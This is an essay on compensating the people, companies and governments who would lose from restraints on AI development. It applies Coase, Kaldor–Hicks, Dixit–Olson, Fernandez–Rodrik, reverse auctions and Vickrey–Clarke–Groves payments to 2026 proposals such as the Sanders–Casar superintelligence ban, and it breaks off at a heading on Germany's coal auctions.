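# Compensating Those Who Lose from Slowing AI Development

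## Who loses when AI is slowed, and what compensation means

Compensation for slowing AI means payment, in money or some other benefit, to those whom a slowdown would leave worse off. Public policy has long faced this problem. When a government closes a fishery or shuts coal mines because the country as a whole will be better off, a smaller number of people lose their boats or their jobs, and the question is whether the rest of the country should make up some of their loss. Restraints on AI, meaning rules or agreements that slow, pause or cap the development of more capable AI, raise the same question for a more unusual group. It includes engineers whose savings are in their employer's shares, governments that hope to lead the world in the technology, and patients who will live to see an AI-assisted cure only if it comes soon.

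People disagree sharply about whether AI should be slowed at all, but they can consider compensation without settling that question. Even those who oppose every restraint may want to know what one would really cost. Supporters of a restraint have a practical reason to care about compensation, because people who stand to lose can block the restraint if they have lawyers and lobbyists.

### The proposals of 2026

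In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development later if necessary, but did not call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows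 for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers' reasoning matters for compensation because a company should lose much less if everyone else slows down too. It would keep its competitive position and lose mostly time, whereas a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals.

How much smaller depends on the design. A few days after the letter, the forecasting group AI Futures set out four options for a US restraint in *How to pace the US frontier*. The bluntest is a temporary pause, under which companies would have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. A looser version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third option would bar companies from using a model in their research until perhaps nine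 months after it finished training. AI Futures likes the fourth option best, a ceiling on risk, but thinks it would be hard to run well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for instance, 1% a month. Under the pause and the 70% rule, companies would keep earning money from their existing models but lose the extra profit from the next one.

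In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a harsher proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also impose an immediate pause on advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that designs better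 AI. In Britain a private member's bill would also ban superintelligence, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop the construction of new AI data centers and the upgrading of existing ones. The moratorium has no end date. It would lapse only when Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth with the public and protect communities near data centers, and only if one of those laws expressly ended it.

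The published terms of the two proposals include no money for the people they would hurt. The full text of the moratorium bill contains no payment to owners, workers or regions. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention compensation, and neither does the earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

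Sanders has also proposed sharing the gains from AI, which is different from compensating people who lose when it is slowed. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million, and would give everyone $1,000 a month, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). An electrician who lost a data center job under a moratorium would get the same payment as everyone else. If the payment came to depend on the value of AI companies, the plan might even increase the number of people who lose from a slowdown, since every recipient would have a small stake in faster AI development.

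### What each group stands to lose

Shareholders lose wealth because part of an AI company's share price rests on profits expected from models it has yet to build, and a restraint delays or eliminates those profits. Lenders have no share in the upside, so they lose only if the borrower cannot repay. The danger for them is unfinished projects, because under the moratorium bill construction may not "commence or proceed". Work would stop at half-built sites, with the loan outstanding and no revenue coming in. Under the same bill, makers of AI chips would lose orders for new American data centers, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. A rule that only shifted computing power toward customers would hurt chip makers much less, because the chips would stay in use.

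The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a starker loss of property. Its new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, and those who had paid for the system would lose their entire investment.

AI staff lose income as well as wealth, including salaries, bonuses and perhaps a career in work they think important. Regions that expect data centers lose construction wages, permanent jobs and local taxes. Estimating the regional loss would require local figures. The U.S. Senate bill would require the Secretary of Energy to collect some of them, including the number of temporary and permanent jobs at each data center and the wages it pays, but it doesn't tie any payment to these figures. Unlike lost wealth, lost income builds up month by month and shrinks when the person or town finds another source of income.

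Customers lose too. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), an argument against the moratorium in a libertarian magazine, points out that AI companies earn money by selling people a service worth more to them than its price. Customers keep the difference, and a restraint takes some of it away. How much they lose depends on whether the restraint covers products they already use. Casar said that the September bill would not pause all AI systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reads it far more broadly. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, and the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Regulators or courts might settle on a narrower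 reading, but on the wording alone the critics have a point. If they are right, customers would lose services they rely on now, which is a bigger and more certain loss than a delay to next year's model.

Governments stand to lose power. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This kind of power is relative, so a leader that is restrained alone may lose its lead. If every country is restrained, the leader could keep its lead, and the countries hoping to catch up would be the ones to object. AI Futures argues that even a purely American restraint would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. That would reduce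 the leader's loss but not eliminate it. Money is poor compensation for this kind of loss. A government can spend a payment on hospitals or warships, but it cannot buy back first place if the payer's purpose is to keep anyone from getting there.

People who are old or ill stand to lose health or life. Casar himself, while presenting the ban, said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". If faster AI development would bring such breakthroughs sooner, some people will die during a slowdown who would otherwise have been saved. Estimates of how many vary enormously. Unlike shareholders, these people have no document that proves their stake, and nobody can say which of today's patients a cure would have reached in time.

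### Gross loss and net loss

Nearly everyone on this list also gains from a restraint if it works, because shareholders, engineers and patients all live in the world it aims to protect. So the figure that matters for compensation is the net loss, which is what a person gives up minus what the lower risk of catastrophe is worth to them.

The correction can be large enough to turn a loser into a winner. To explain their risk ceiling, the forecasters at AI Futures use example figures of a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and around 40% with the ceiling in place, though they stress that these figures are highly uncertain. Suppose a shareholder accepts them and assumes that shares are worth nothing after a takeover. Without the restraint, a holding worth $100 if the world survives has an expected value of $25. With the restraint, the chance of survival rises to 60%, so the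 shareholder gains if the holding keeps more than about $42 of its $100 value. The restraint could destroy more than half the company's value and still leave this shareholder better off, even counting only money. In general, the shareholder gains whenever f × (1 − q) is greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance of catastrophe without the restraint, q is the chance with it, and f is the fraction of value that survives the restraint.

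Now take a neighbor with the same shares who thinks the risk is 1% without the restraint and half a percent with it. For the neighbor, any fall in value of more than about half a percent is a net loss. The two hold identical shares and would want entirely different payments. (The sum also flatters the restraint a little, since a holder who means to sell next spring cares about the price next spring, and that price reflects what other investors believe about the risk.)

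Something like this probably explains why some of the people with most to lose are in favor. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Scholz may well be poorer under a ban and still consider himself better off overall. But the endorsements don't show what the typical AI engineer would accept, because they come from a handful of volunteers. Nor do the 1,224 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", which support tools that would permit a slowdown and don't commit anyone to bearing the losses from one.

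Many workers outside the industry gain from delay, whether or not they fear a catastrophe. The findings in the moratorium bill before the U.S. Senate include Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sanders chose that quotation to alarm, and the forecast may be wrong. If it is roughly right, a bookkeeper who would have lost her job in 2028 and instead loses it in 2031 gains three years of wages, minus whatever other work would have paid. An electrician who was going to wire a data center loses that work under the same law, and the two may share a household.

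### The economists' terms

A side payment is money or another benefit that a party receives for accepting a restraint it would otherwise oppose. The standard the restraint has to meet determines whether such payments are needed and how large they must be.

Suppose a restraint on AI is worth $100 billion in total to those who gain from it and costs those who lose $60 billion in total. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Without compensation, the losers are still $60 billion worse off. If the winners pay each loser the full amount of their loss, some people are better off and nobody is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The claim that slowing AI would benefit the world as a whole is normally a Kaldor–Hicks claim. Compensation could turn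 the slowdown into a Pareto improvement, but the test leaves out the practical difficulty of getting the right amounts to the right people.

The test also needs a way to put a money value on each loss, and there are two. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid the loss. Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which the person would agree to bear it. The two are about the same for a few shares that trade every day. They can be very different for a chance of staying alive, because willingness to pay cannot exceed what a person owns or can borrow, while willingness to accept has no upper limit. Which one to use depends on who holds the right. If companies have a right to build more capable AI, the public must offer them at least what they are willing to accept. If the public has a right not to run the risk, the companies should make the offers, and they are owed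 nothing if the public refuses.

A government can pay a modest sum to everyone at risk before the losses are known, or wait and pay only those who turn out to have lost. Waiting avoids paying people who were never harmed, but it requires proof of which models, profits or cures would have existed without the restraint. Early payment is also hard under the 2026 proposals because they don't fix the length of the delay. The moratorium ends when Congress acts and the Sanders–Casar pause ends when a new department is ready, so on the first day nobody could say whether investors were losing six months or ten years. Paying for each month of delay would solve that problem for a company or a laid-off worker. It would not help a patient who dies in the fourth month, so compensation for that patient has to come early or take some form other than a check to the heirs.

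### Why pay anyone

One reason to compensate people is fairness. If a restraint makes the whole public safer, it seems wrong that a few people who broke no law should bear the losses. Some investors, however, had some warning that a halt might come. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. The share price paid by investors who bought in after such statements presumably allowed for that risk. A cancer patient made no such bet, so on grounds of fairness the patient's claim looks a good deal stronger than the investor's, although the investor's is far easier to calculate.

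The law can also require a government to pay, regardless of what people think is fair. In the United States, the Constitution requires just compensation when government action against private property counts as a taking. This protects property owners but offers little to an engineer whose career stalls or a patient whose treatment is delayed.

Compensation can also serve as a side payment to buy off opposition. For that purpose, the power to block the restraint matters more than the size of the loss. A chip maker with allies in Congress gets an offer, while a hospice patient with a much graver loss does not. Some opponents also can't be won over with money. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation. A larger budget for paying shareholders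 would not answer that objection and might strengthen it. An engineer who endorses the ban and loses a fortune by it may have a claim in fairness, but would not get a side payment because nobody needs to buy that engineer's consent.

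## When a side payment can buy consent

### Coase's bargain

If a restraint is worth $100 billion to those who gain from it and costs the losers $60 billion, both sides come out ahead if the winners pay the losers any sum between those two amounts. A payment of $80 billion splits the gain evenly, leaving each side $20 billion better off.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase, gives the classic reason to expect people to strike such deals unaided. Coase imagined a cattle-raiser with three steers living next to a farmer, with no fence between them. The third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose it earns its owner $2. If the cattle-raiser doesn't have to pay for the damage, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to get rid of the steer, and both gain. If he does have to pay, the steer costs him more than it earns, so he gets rid of it without being paid. The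 law changes who pays whom, but the herd ends up the same size. A steer that earned $4 would stay under either rule.

By the same logic, a restraint on AI that is worth more than it costs should come about whether or not companies have a right to build what they like.

Coase's argument assumed that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". In practice, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. For something like factory smoke, which may affect a vast number of people, he suggested direct government regulation as an alternative. Later economists turned the argument into the "Coase theorem" and added conditions. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version, in which voluntary bargaining produces an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and enforced,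 everyone has complete information and negotiation is free. According to Medema (2020), some economists accept versions of the theorem that others think are demonstrably false.

Complete information is hard to get when companies can profit by exaggerating their losses. But the bargain can fail even when everyone knows every gain and loss.

### Free riding among those who should pay

In Coase's example, there is only one farmer, who pays because nobody else will. A restraint on AI would protect many people at once, including those who paid nothing, so each of them would rather the others paid.

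Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had overlooked an implication of voluntary bargaining, which is that people can decline to take part. Each person first decides alone whether to participate, and those who do then make a deal among themselves.

Suppose that the $100 billion gain is divided equally among ten groups, that the losers will accept $60 billion, and that the groups that take part share this payment equally. If all ten take part, each pays $6 billion and comes out $4 billion ahead. But any one of them could keep its full $10 billion by leaving the other nine to pay, so full participation is unstable. Participation is stable at seven groups, because if one of them left, the remaining six would only break even and wouldn't make the payment. Each of the seven therefore stays and gains about $1.4 billion, while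 the other three gain $10 billion each.

That outcome is efficient, though not very fair, but nothing determines which seven groups join. It is just as stable for no group to join, since a group that joins alone achieves nothing. If the groups can't coordinate, and each joins with the probability that makes joining and staying away equally attractive, that probability is about 29%. Seven or more then join less than 1% of the time, so the deal almost never happens, even though it would produce $40 billion of profit and everyone knows all the numbers. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their model that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one.

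Ellingsen and Paltseva consider two replies from defenders of Coase. The first is that the example breaks the condition that property rights be well defined, because nobody can shut a non-payer out of a public good. The second is that people should be able to coordinate on an efficient outcome, since one exists. To answer both, Ellingsen and Paltseva describe two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But one family can refuse to contribute and negotiate for access later, when it will get half of what access is worth to it. The other family, buying alone, does slightly better with the cheap cable. It gains 5 and the family that refused gains 10, so they gain 15 in total instead of 16, even though the buyer could have cut the other family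 off. (Ellingsen and Paltseva admit that this depends on the debatable assumption that a family which stays out can't make an offer of its own first.) Safety from an AI catastrophe is a harder case than electricity, because nobody can disconnect a neighbor who hasn't paid for it.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had volunteers play the Dixit–Olson game in a laboratory. The results fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts.

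Dixit and Olson's own remedy is a form of coercion, and the obvious form for governments is taxation. A tax of $6 billion on each of the ten groups would cover the whole cost and leave every group $4 billion better off, including those that would have stayed out of a voluntary deal. This is a good reason to expect serious compensation for slowing AI to come from a national budget rather than a voluntary fund. It also suggests that compensation between countries would be harder to arrange, because they have no common tax collector.

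Where nobody can tax, people can try conditional promises. A forum proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, asks whether researchers at the leading companies might pledge to pause their work on condition that others do too. That pledge concerns work, not money, but the ten groups could similarly sign a promise to pay that binds only if all ten sign. A single refusal would then cancel the deal, so each group does better to sign. But if one group refuses anyway, the other nine could still get $90 billion of safety for $60 billion, and they would be strongly tempted to drop the condition and go ahead. The tenth group won't sign if it expects them to do that.

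### Voters who don't know which side they are on

A government that can tax the winners still needs enough votes to pass the policy. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed how a majority can reject a change that a majority would have welcomed afterwards. This can happen because some voters can't tell in advance whether they will win or lose, even if all voters are rational and none are averse to risk.

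Imagine 100 voters deciding on a restraint. If it passes, 59 of them will gain 1 each and 41 will lose 1 each, for a total gain of 18. If everyone knew their own fate, it would pass by 59 to 41. But only 49 know that they will gain. The other 51 know that ten of them will gain and 41 will lose, and have no idea which. Each of the 51 therefore expects

(10 × 1 − 41 × 1) / 51 = −31/51 ≈ −0.61

and votes no. The restraint fails by 51 to 49.

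The 49 can get the restraint passed by giving up 31 in total, or about 0.63 each. This gives each of the 51 about 0.61, which cancels their expected loss, and slightly more would win their votes. The 49 keep a surplus of 18, which equals the total gain from the restraint because the transfer only moves money between voters.

In the case of AI, many people are probably in the position of the 51. A paralegal, for example, can't tell from forecasts whether a restraint on AI would let her keep her job for several more years, or whether her firm had no plans to replace her and the delay would only deprive her of a cheaper legal tool or a better drug.

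Equal payments to all 51 still leave 41 of them about 0.39 worse off each, while the lucky ten finish 1.61 ahead. The 49 could instead hold the 31 back until the results are in, then give about 0.76 to each actual loser. Like insurance, this is just as attractive beforehand and costs the same, but it leaves each loser only 0.24 down. Resources' *Compensating Losers When Cost-Effective Environmental Policies Are Adopted* makes the same case for environmental rules, arguing that people who doubt they will come out ahead might routinely support worthwhile policies if they knew that compensation would at least reduce the biggest losses. Making all 41 losers whole would cost 41 and leave the 49 with 8 between them, but it is the only version that is a Pareto improvement once the results are known.

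Fernandez and Rodrik thought it "trivially" true that such transfers could win the vote in most models, but they worried that the majority would break its promise afterwards. They had in mind the reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up to trade against the wishes of business. Business then became the strongest defender of the new policy.

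Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake is easier to correct, because once a reform is in force people find out how they fare and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they never learn how they would have fared, so they go on rejecting it. This creates a bias toward the status quo, which for AI is whatever pace the companies choose, since nobody needs to win a vote for development to continue.

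I doubt that the part about learning carries over so neatly.

The costs of a restraint on AI would show up in share prices and layoffs. Its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, but voters couldn't check whether the disaster would have happened without it. After living with the restraint, they could turn against it even if it had protected them. However, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original paper of the same title, argues that reforms create their own supporters. People move into the activities that a reform favors and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it at the start. Engineers who left model-building to become safety assessors might well do the same.

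### Payment goes to those who can block

The 49 certain winners in the example need only two more votes for a majority. If they offer just over 0.61 each to two of the doubters, the restraint passes by 51 to 49 at a total cost of about 1.22, instead of the 31 it would cost to win over all 51. The other 49 doubters get nothing and still expect to lose as much as before.

Legislatures are messier than this, but the incentive is the same. Whoever is trying to pass a measure pays for the consent it needs and has no political reason to pay for more. Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 is a stark example. The law professor Michael Trebilcock recounts in a book excerpt in Policy Options that Parliament set aside £20 million for plantation owners, almost 40% of the British budget at the time. The Act at first freed only children under six and made the other enslaved people "apprentices" until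 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because the bill had to pass the House of Lords, where plantation owners were strongly represented. The money went to the owners rather than the enslaved, who had lost incomparably more than the owners stood to lose but had no votes in the Lords.

When a group is small and easy to find, it can organize to block a measure, and a government knows whom to pay. After its 1988 trade agreement with the United States, Canada paid wine growers $8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, *Buy-in for Buyouts*, 2023). More than 70% of the vineyards in British Columbia took the offer, and the group that had fought hardest against opening the market dropped its opposition.

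Scattered losers also face the free-rider problem among themselves. Suppose a restraint costs three chip makers $2 billion each and 100 million customers $60 each, so that each group loses $6 billion. Each chip maker will spend $20 million on lobbyists to protect $2 billion, but no customer will give up a weekend to write to Congress over $60, especially when customers who did nothing would benefit equally from a successful campaign. Patients may have far more than $60 at stake, but they are even less able to organize, because the sickest have the least time and strength.

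If compensation for slowing AI is left to bargaining, it will probably go to chip makers, the leading AI companies and perhaps a few states with many data centers. Anyone who wants it to reach patients or small suppliers has to write them into the law for reasons of fairness, or tie their payment to one that somebody powerful wants.

Voters, however, slightly prefer compensating workers to compensating companies. Arel-Bundock and Pelc surveyed 6,000 Americans about a plan to close coal plants, described as compensating either "the coal industry" or "coal workers". Naming workers instead of the industry raised support by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who took a side, 61% backed the coal buyout. A scheme will therefore lean toward workers if it has to please voters and toward companies if it has to please lobbyists. Public support for paying workers has limits, though.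 *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) reports that governments increasingly pay people to stop work that causes pollution, and that these schemes often meet with protests even where they would make society better off.

Organized losers do not always get the compensation they demand. Trebilcock points out that since the 1980s many countries have privatized state companies, deregulated industries and greatly expanded environmental and safety rules, often over the opposition of concentrated interests. He credits political leaders who softened the losses and appealed to people's values as well as their interests. Governments often soften losses without paying anyone, by exempting what already exists, as when a city lets old buildings stand under a new zoning law, or by phasing a rule in slowly. A restraint that applied only to new AI models would also soften losses, because companies could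 keep selling their old ones.

Another approach is to reduce employees' loss before bargaining starts. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum discussion, includes a suggestion that AI companies pay their staff mainly in money that would keep its value if work on more capable models stopped, and perhaps buy back shares that employees already hold. Engineers would then have less reason to resist a pause, but their loss would pass to the remaining shareholders, who might resist harder.

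Some people won't consent at any of these prices. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) showed nearly 600 people in Boston pictures of their own neighborhoods with new housing added. Offering compensation raised support for market-rate housing nearby but did not change support for affordable housing, perhaps because affordable housing evokes attitudes that have little to do with money.

### Does paying opponents reward obstruction?

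Many people dislike paying those who block reforms. Arel-Bundock and Pelc separate two objections that people often confuse. The first, which economists call moral hazard, is that if the government pays the makers of one harmful chemical to accept regulation, the makers of the next will hold out for the same deal. The second, which Arel-Bundock and Pelc call moral aversion, is that people who have blocked a beneficial reform don't deserve the money, regardless of the consequences. In their surveys, moral aversion mattered more. Reading an argument about moral hazard lowered support for a coal buyout but had no clear effect on support for buying out the tax-preparation industry.

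Coase saw the incentive problem in his own example, where a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to get a bigger payment for shrinking it. He wasn't much troubled, since such maneuvers come before the agreement and don't change the size of the herd in the long run. That reasoning is fair for cattle but less reassuring for AI, where the equivalent maneuver is to start a larger training run or order more chips before the talks begin. The larger training run may itself be the danger that the restraint is meant to prevent.

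A standing promise of compensation could do harm even if nobody obstructs anything. Kaplow (2003), studying how governments should handle losses from legal change, stresses that compensation changes what people do beforehand and how much risk they bear. An investor who expects a full refund if Congress bans superintelligence has no financial reason to avoid a company that is trying to build it.

The main reply to the objection is to treat each buyout as an exception. Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest that moral hazard matters less when a reform is a one-off and when the stalemate has lasted so long that few other groups could treat it as a precedent. They therefore favor deciding case by case over a general policy of paying. A restraint on AI only partly fits these conditions. A single treaty might count as a one-off, but a government that tightened the limits every year or two would negotiate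 with the same few companies each time. It could protect itself by basing payments on what a company owned on a date before the talks began, so that companies would gain nothing by rushing to expand afterward.

A government could also base payments only on losses, regardless of who obstructed the restraint. If an engineer who campaigned for the restraint gets the same rate as one who campaigned against it, obstruction earns no premium. This answers much of the complaint about desert, but it costs more because it also pays people who would have consented for free. A company with a real veto may still turn down the standard rate and ask for more.

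Refusing on principle to buy consent can also cost money. In 1985, US senators Rudy Boschwitz and David Boren proposed replacing federal support for farm commodities with payments to farmers that would phase out over six years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan would cost $51 billion over the first three years. Republicans wanted the reform but rejected the plan as too expensive. Arel-Bundock and Pelc report that the old program then cost $25.8 billion in its first year alone, and that keeping it soon cost more than the buyout would have.

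## Finding out how much each loser must be paid

A government that wants to pay a company for slowing down has to know what the company would lose, and the best source for that is the company itself, which will receive the money. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) divides what an owner loses by shutting a coal plant early into severance pay for the workers, penalties for broken contracts, the cost of cleaning up the site, and the profit the plant would have made in its remaining years. An auditor can check the first three against documents, but the lost profit is a forecast, and the owner has a strong incentive to overstate it.

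An AI company's loss would have to be estimated almost entirely from forecasts, because the company would be claiming profits on a model it hasn't trained yet.

The government can avoid asking companies what they would lose by paying them according to a formula, such as a fixed sum for each chip a company owned last January, or by offering a fixed price that they can accept or refuse. Companies then gain nothing by exaggerating their losses. But the government has to guess the right figure, and a company that finds it too low will refuse if it can. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, with one buyer and one seller, a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of what the two could have gained with full information, as long as the median of the seller's possible costs is below the median of the buyer's possible values. That is respectable for such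 a crude method, but half is a lot to lose if the deal is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Competition can do better, provided the government doesn't need everyone.

### Any three of five firms

Suppose that stopping some line of AI work would cost five firms $2 billion, $3 billion, $5 billion, $8 billion and $12 billion. Each firm knows its own cost, but the state knows none of them. The state needs any three firms to stop, so it holds a reverse auction in which each firm bids the payment it would accept to stop. The three lowest bidders stop, and the state pays each of them the fourth-lowest bid.

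If everyone bids honestly, the firms with costs of 2, 3 and 5 stop and receive 8 each. The state pays 24 in total, although stopping costs the firms only 10.

Bidding its true cost is also each firm's best strategy. The bid of the firm with a cost of 5 decides whether it wins but not what it receives, because a losing rival's bid sets the price. If it bids 7, it still receives 8. If it bids 9, it loses the auction and misses a profit of 3. Bidding too low can also hurt it. If one of the expensive firms had bid 4, the firm could win by bidding below 4, but it would receive only 4 for a loss of 5.

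The state pays the extra 14 to get firms to bid their true costs. If it tried to save that money by paying each winner only what it bid, the firms would change their bids. The firm with a cost of 2 would try to guess the fourth-lowest bid and bid just below it.

The bill climbs quickly as the state needs more of the firms:

| Firms that must stop | Their true cost | What the state pays |
|---|---|---|
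| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 | 18 | 48 |

The table can't go on to five, because there would be no losing bid left to set the price.

### All five firms

Now suppose the restraint is worth 40 if all five firms stop, and nothing if even one carries on. The firms lose 30 in total, so there is a gain of 10 to share. But each firm now has a veto, because no rival can replace it. The firm with a cost of 5 could claim a cost of 14, and the deal would still look worthwhile. If two firms exaggerate by this much, the claims add up to more than 40 and the deal collapses.

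The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule gives firms a reason to report their costs honestly. Each firm reports its cost, and the restraint goes ahead if the reports add up to no more than 40. The state then pays each firm 40 minus the total reported by the other four. A firm's report affects whether the deal happens, but not how much the firm is paid if it does. A firm that exaggerates its cost risks blocking a deal that would have made it a profit, and one that understates its cost risks pushing through a deal that leaves it worse off.

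The firm with a cost of 5 receives 15, which is the restraint's value of 40 minus the other firms' total cost of 25. This equals the firm's own cost plus the whole gain of 10. Every other firm also receives its own cost plus 10, so the five payments are 12, 13, 15, 18 and 22. They add up to 80, twice what the restraint is worth.

A holdout is a party that uses its veto to get a larger payment, by delaying or by exaggerating its loss. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the state pays every firm what it could have demanded as the last holdout, after the other four had signed at cost. With n firms, a total cost of C and a restraint worth V, the state pays C + n(V − C). This exceeds V by (n − 1)(V − C), which here is 4 × 10 = 40. The shortfall grows as the restraint becomes more worthwhile, because each firm can extract more.

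The firms lose only 30 and keep the other 50 of the 80 they are paid, so the country as a whole still comes out 10 ahead. But taxpayers would pay 80 for something worth 40 to them, and if collecting the tax wastes more than an eighth of the money, the country loses too. If the state could be sure that no firm's cost was above 15, it would never need to pay any firm more than that, and the bill would fall to 70, which is still far more than the 40 taxpayers gain.

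### Why no cleverer rule solves this

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that the problem can arise with only one buyer and one seller. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, and neither value gives any clue to the other. The ranges of possible values overlap, so a sale might or might not be worthwhile. Both sides can walk away, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

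Suppose a restraint is worth 40 to a government and would cost a single company 30. The company should receive the full 40 so that it has no reason to exaggerate its cost, and the government should pay only 30 so that it has no reason to understate what the restraint is worth to it. Somebody else has to provide the remaining 10.

The theorem depends on the overlap between the possible values and costs of restraint. If everyone knew that restraint was worth at least 35 and cost at most 33, both sides could accept a price of 34. The theorem also assumes that the value each side places on extra money doesn't depend on how much it already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found that efficient trade is sometimes possible. Their result may help more with individuals, whose wealth affects what they will accept, than with very large companies.

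Agreement is harder to reach when more parties must all consent. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a proposal that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from it and these amounts are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls toward zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is worthwhile.

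Suppose a hundred firms must all stop. Each would lose either 2 or 8, with equal odds, and the restraint is worth 600. The total loss will be around 500 and will almost never exceed 600, so the deal is nearly always worth making. But a firm that would lose 2 can claim 8. The lie adds only 6 to the total, which will hardly ever change the decision, so the firm will lie unless it is paid close to 8 for telling the truth. Paying all hundred firms 8 would cost 800, more than the restraint is worth. The state could threaten to cancel the deal more often when claims are high, but one claim among a hundred barely changes the total, so the state would have to cancel a great many good deals before lying became risky.

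Adding traders to an ordinary market, by contrast, can make it more efficient, as Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) showed in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to another seller, but nobody can replace a party with a veto.

So an auction suits a restraint that the government can divide up. If the aim were to cut the computing power spent on making AI models more capable by 30%, the government could buy the cut from whichever companies would accept the least money for it. An auction wouldn't suit a pause that fails if one leading company carries on. A legislature can remove each leading company's veto over the pause by ordering all the companies to stop, but nobody can give that order to sovereign states. The legislature would still have to work out what to pay the companies by audit or formula.

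### Germany's hard-coal auctions

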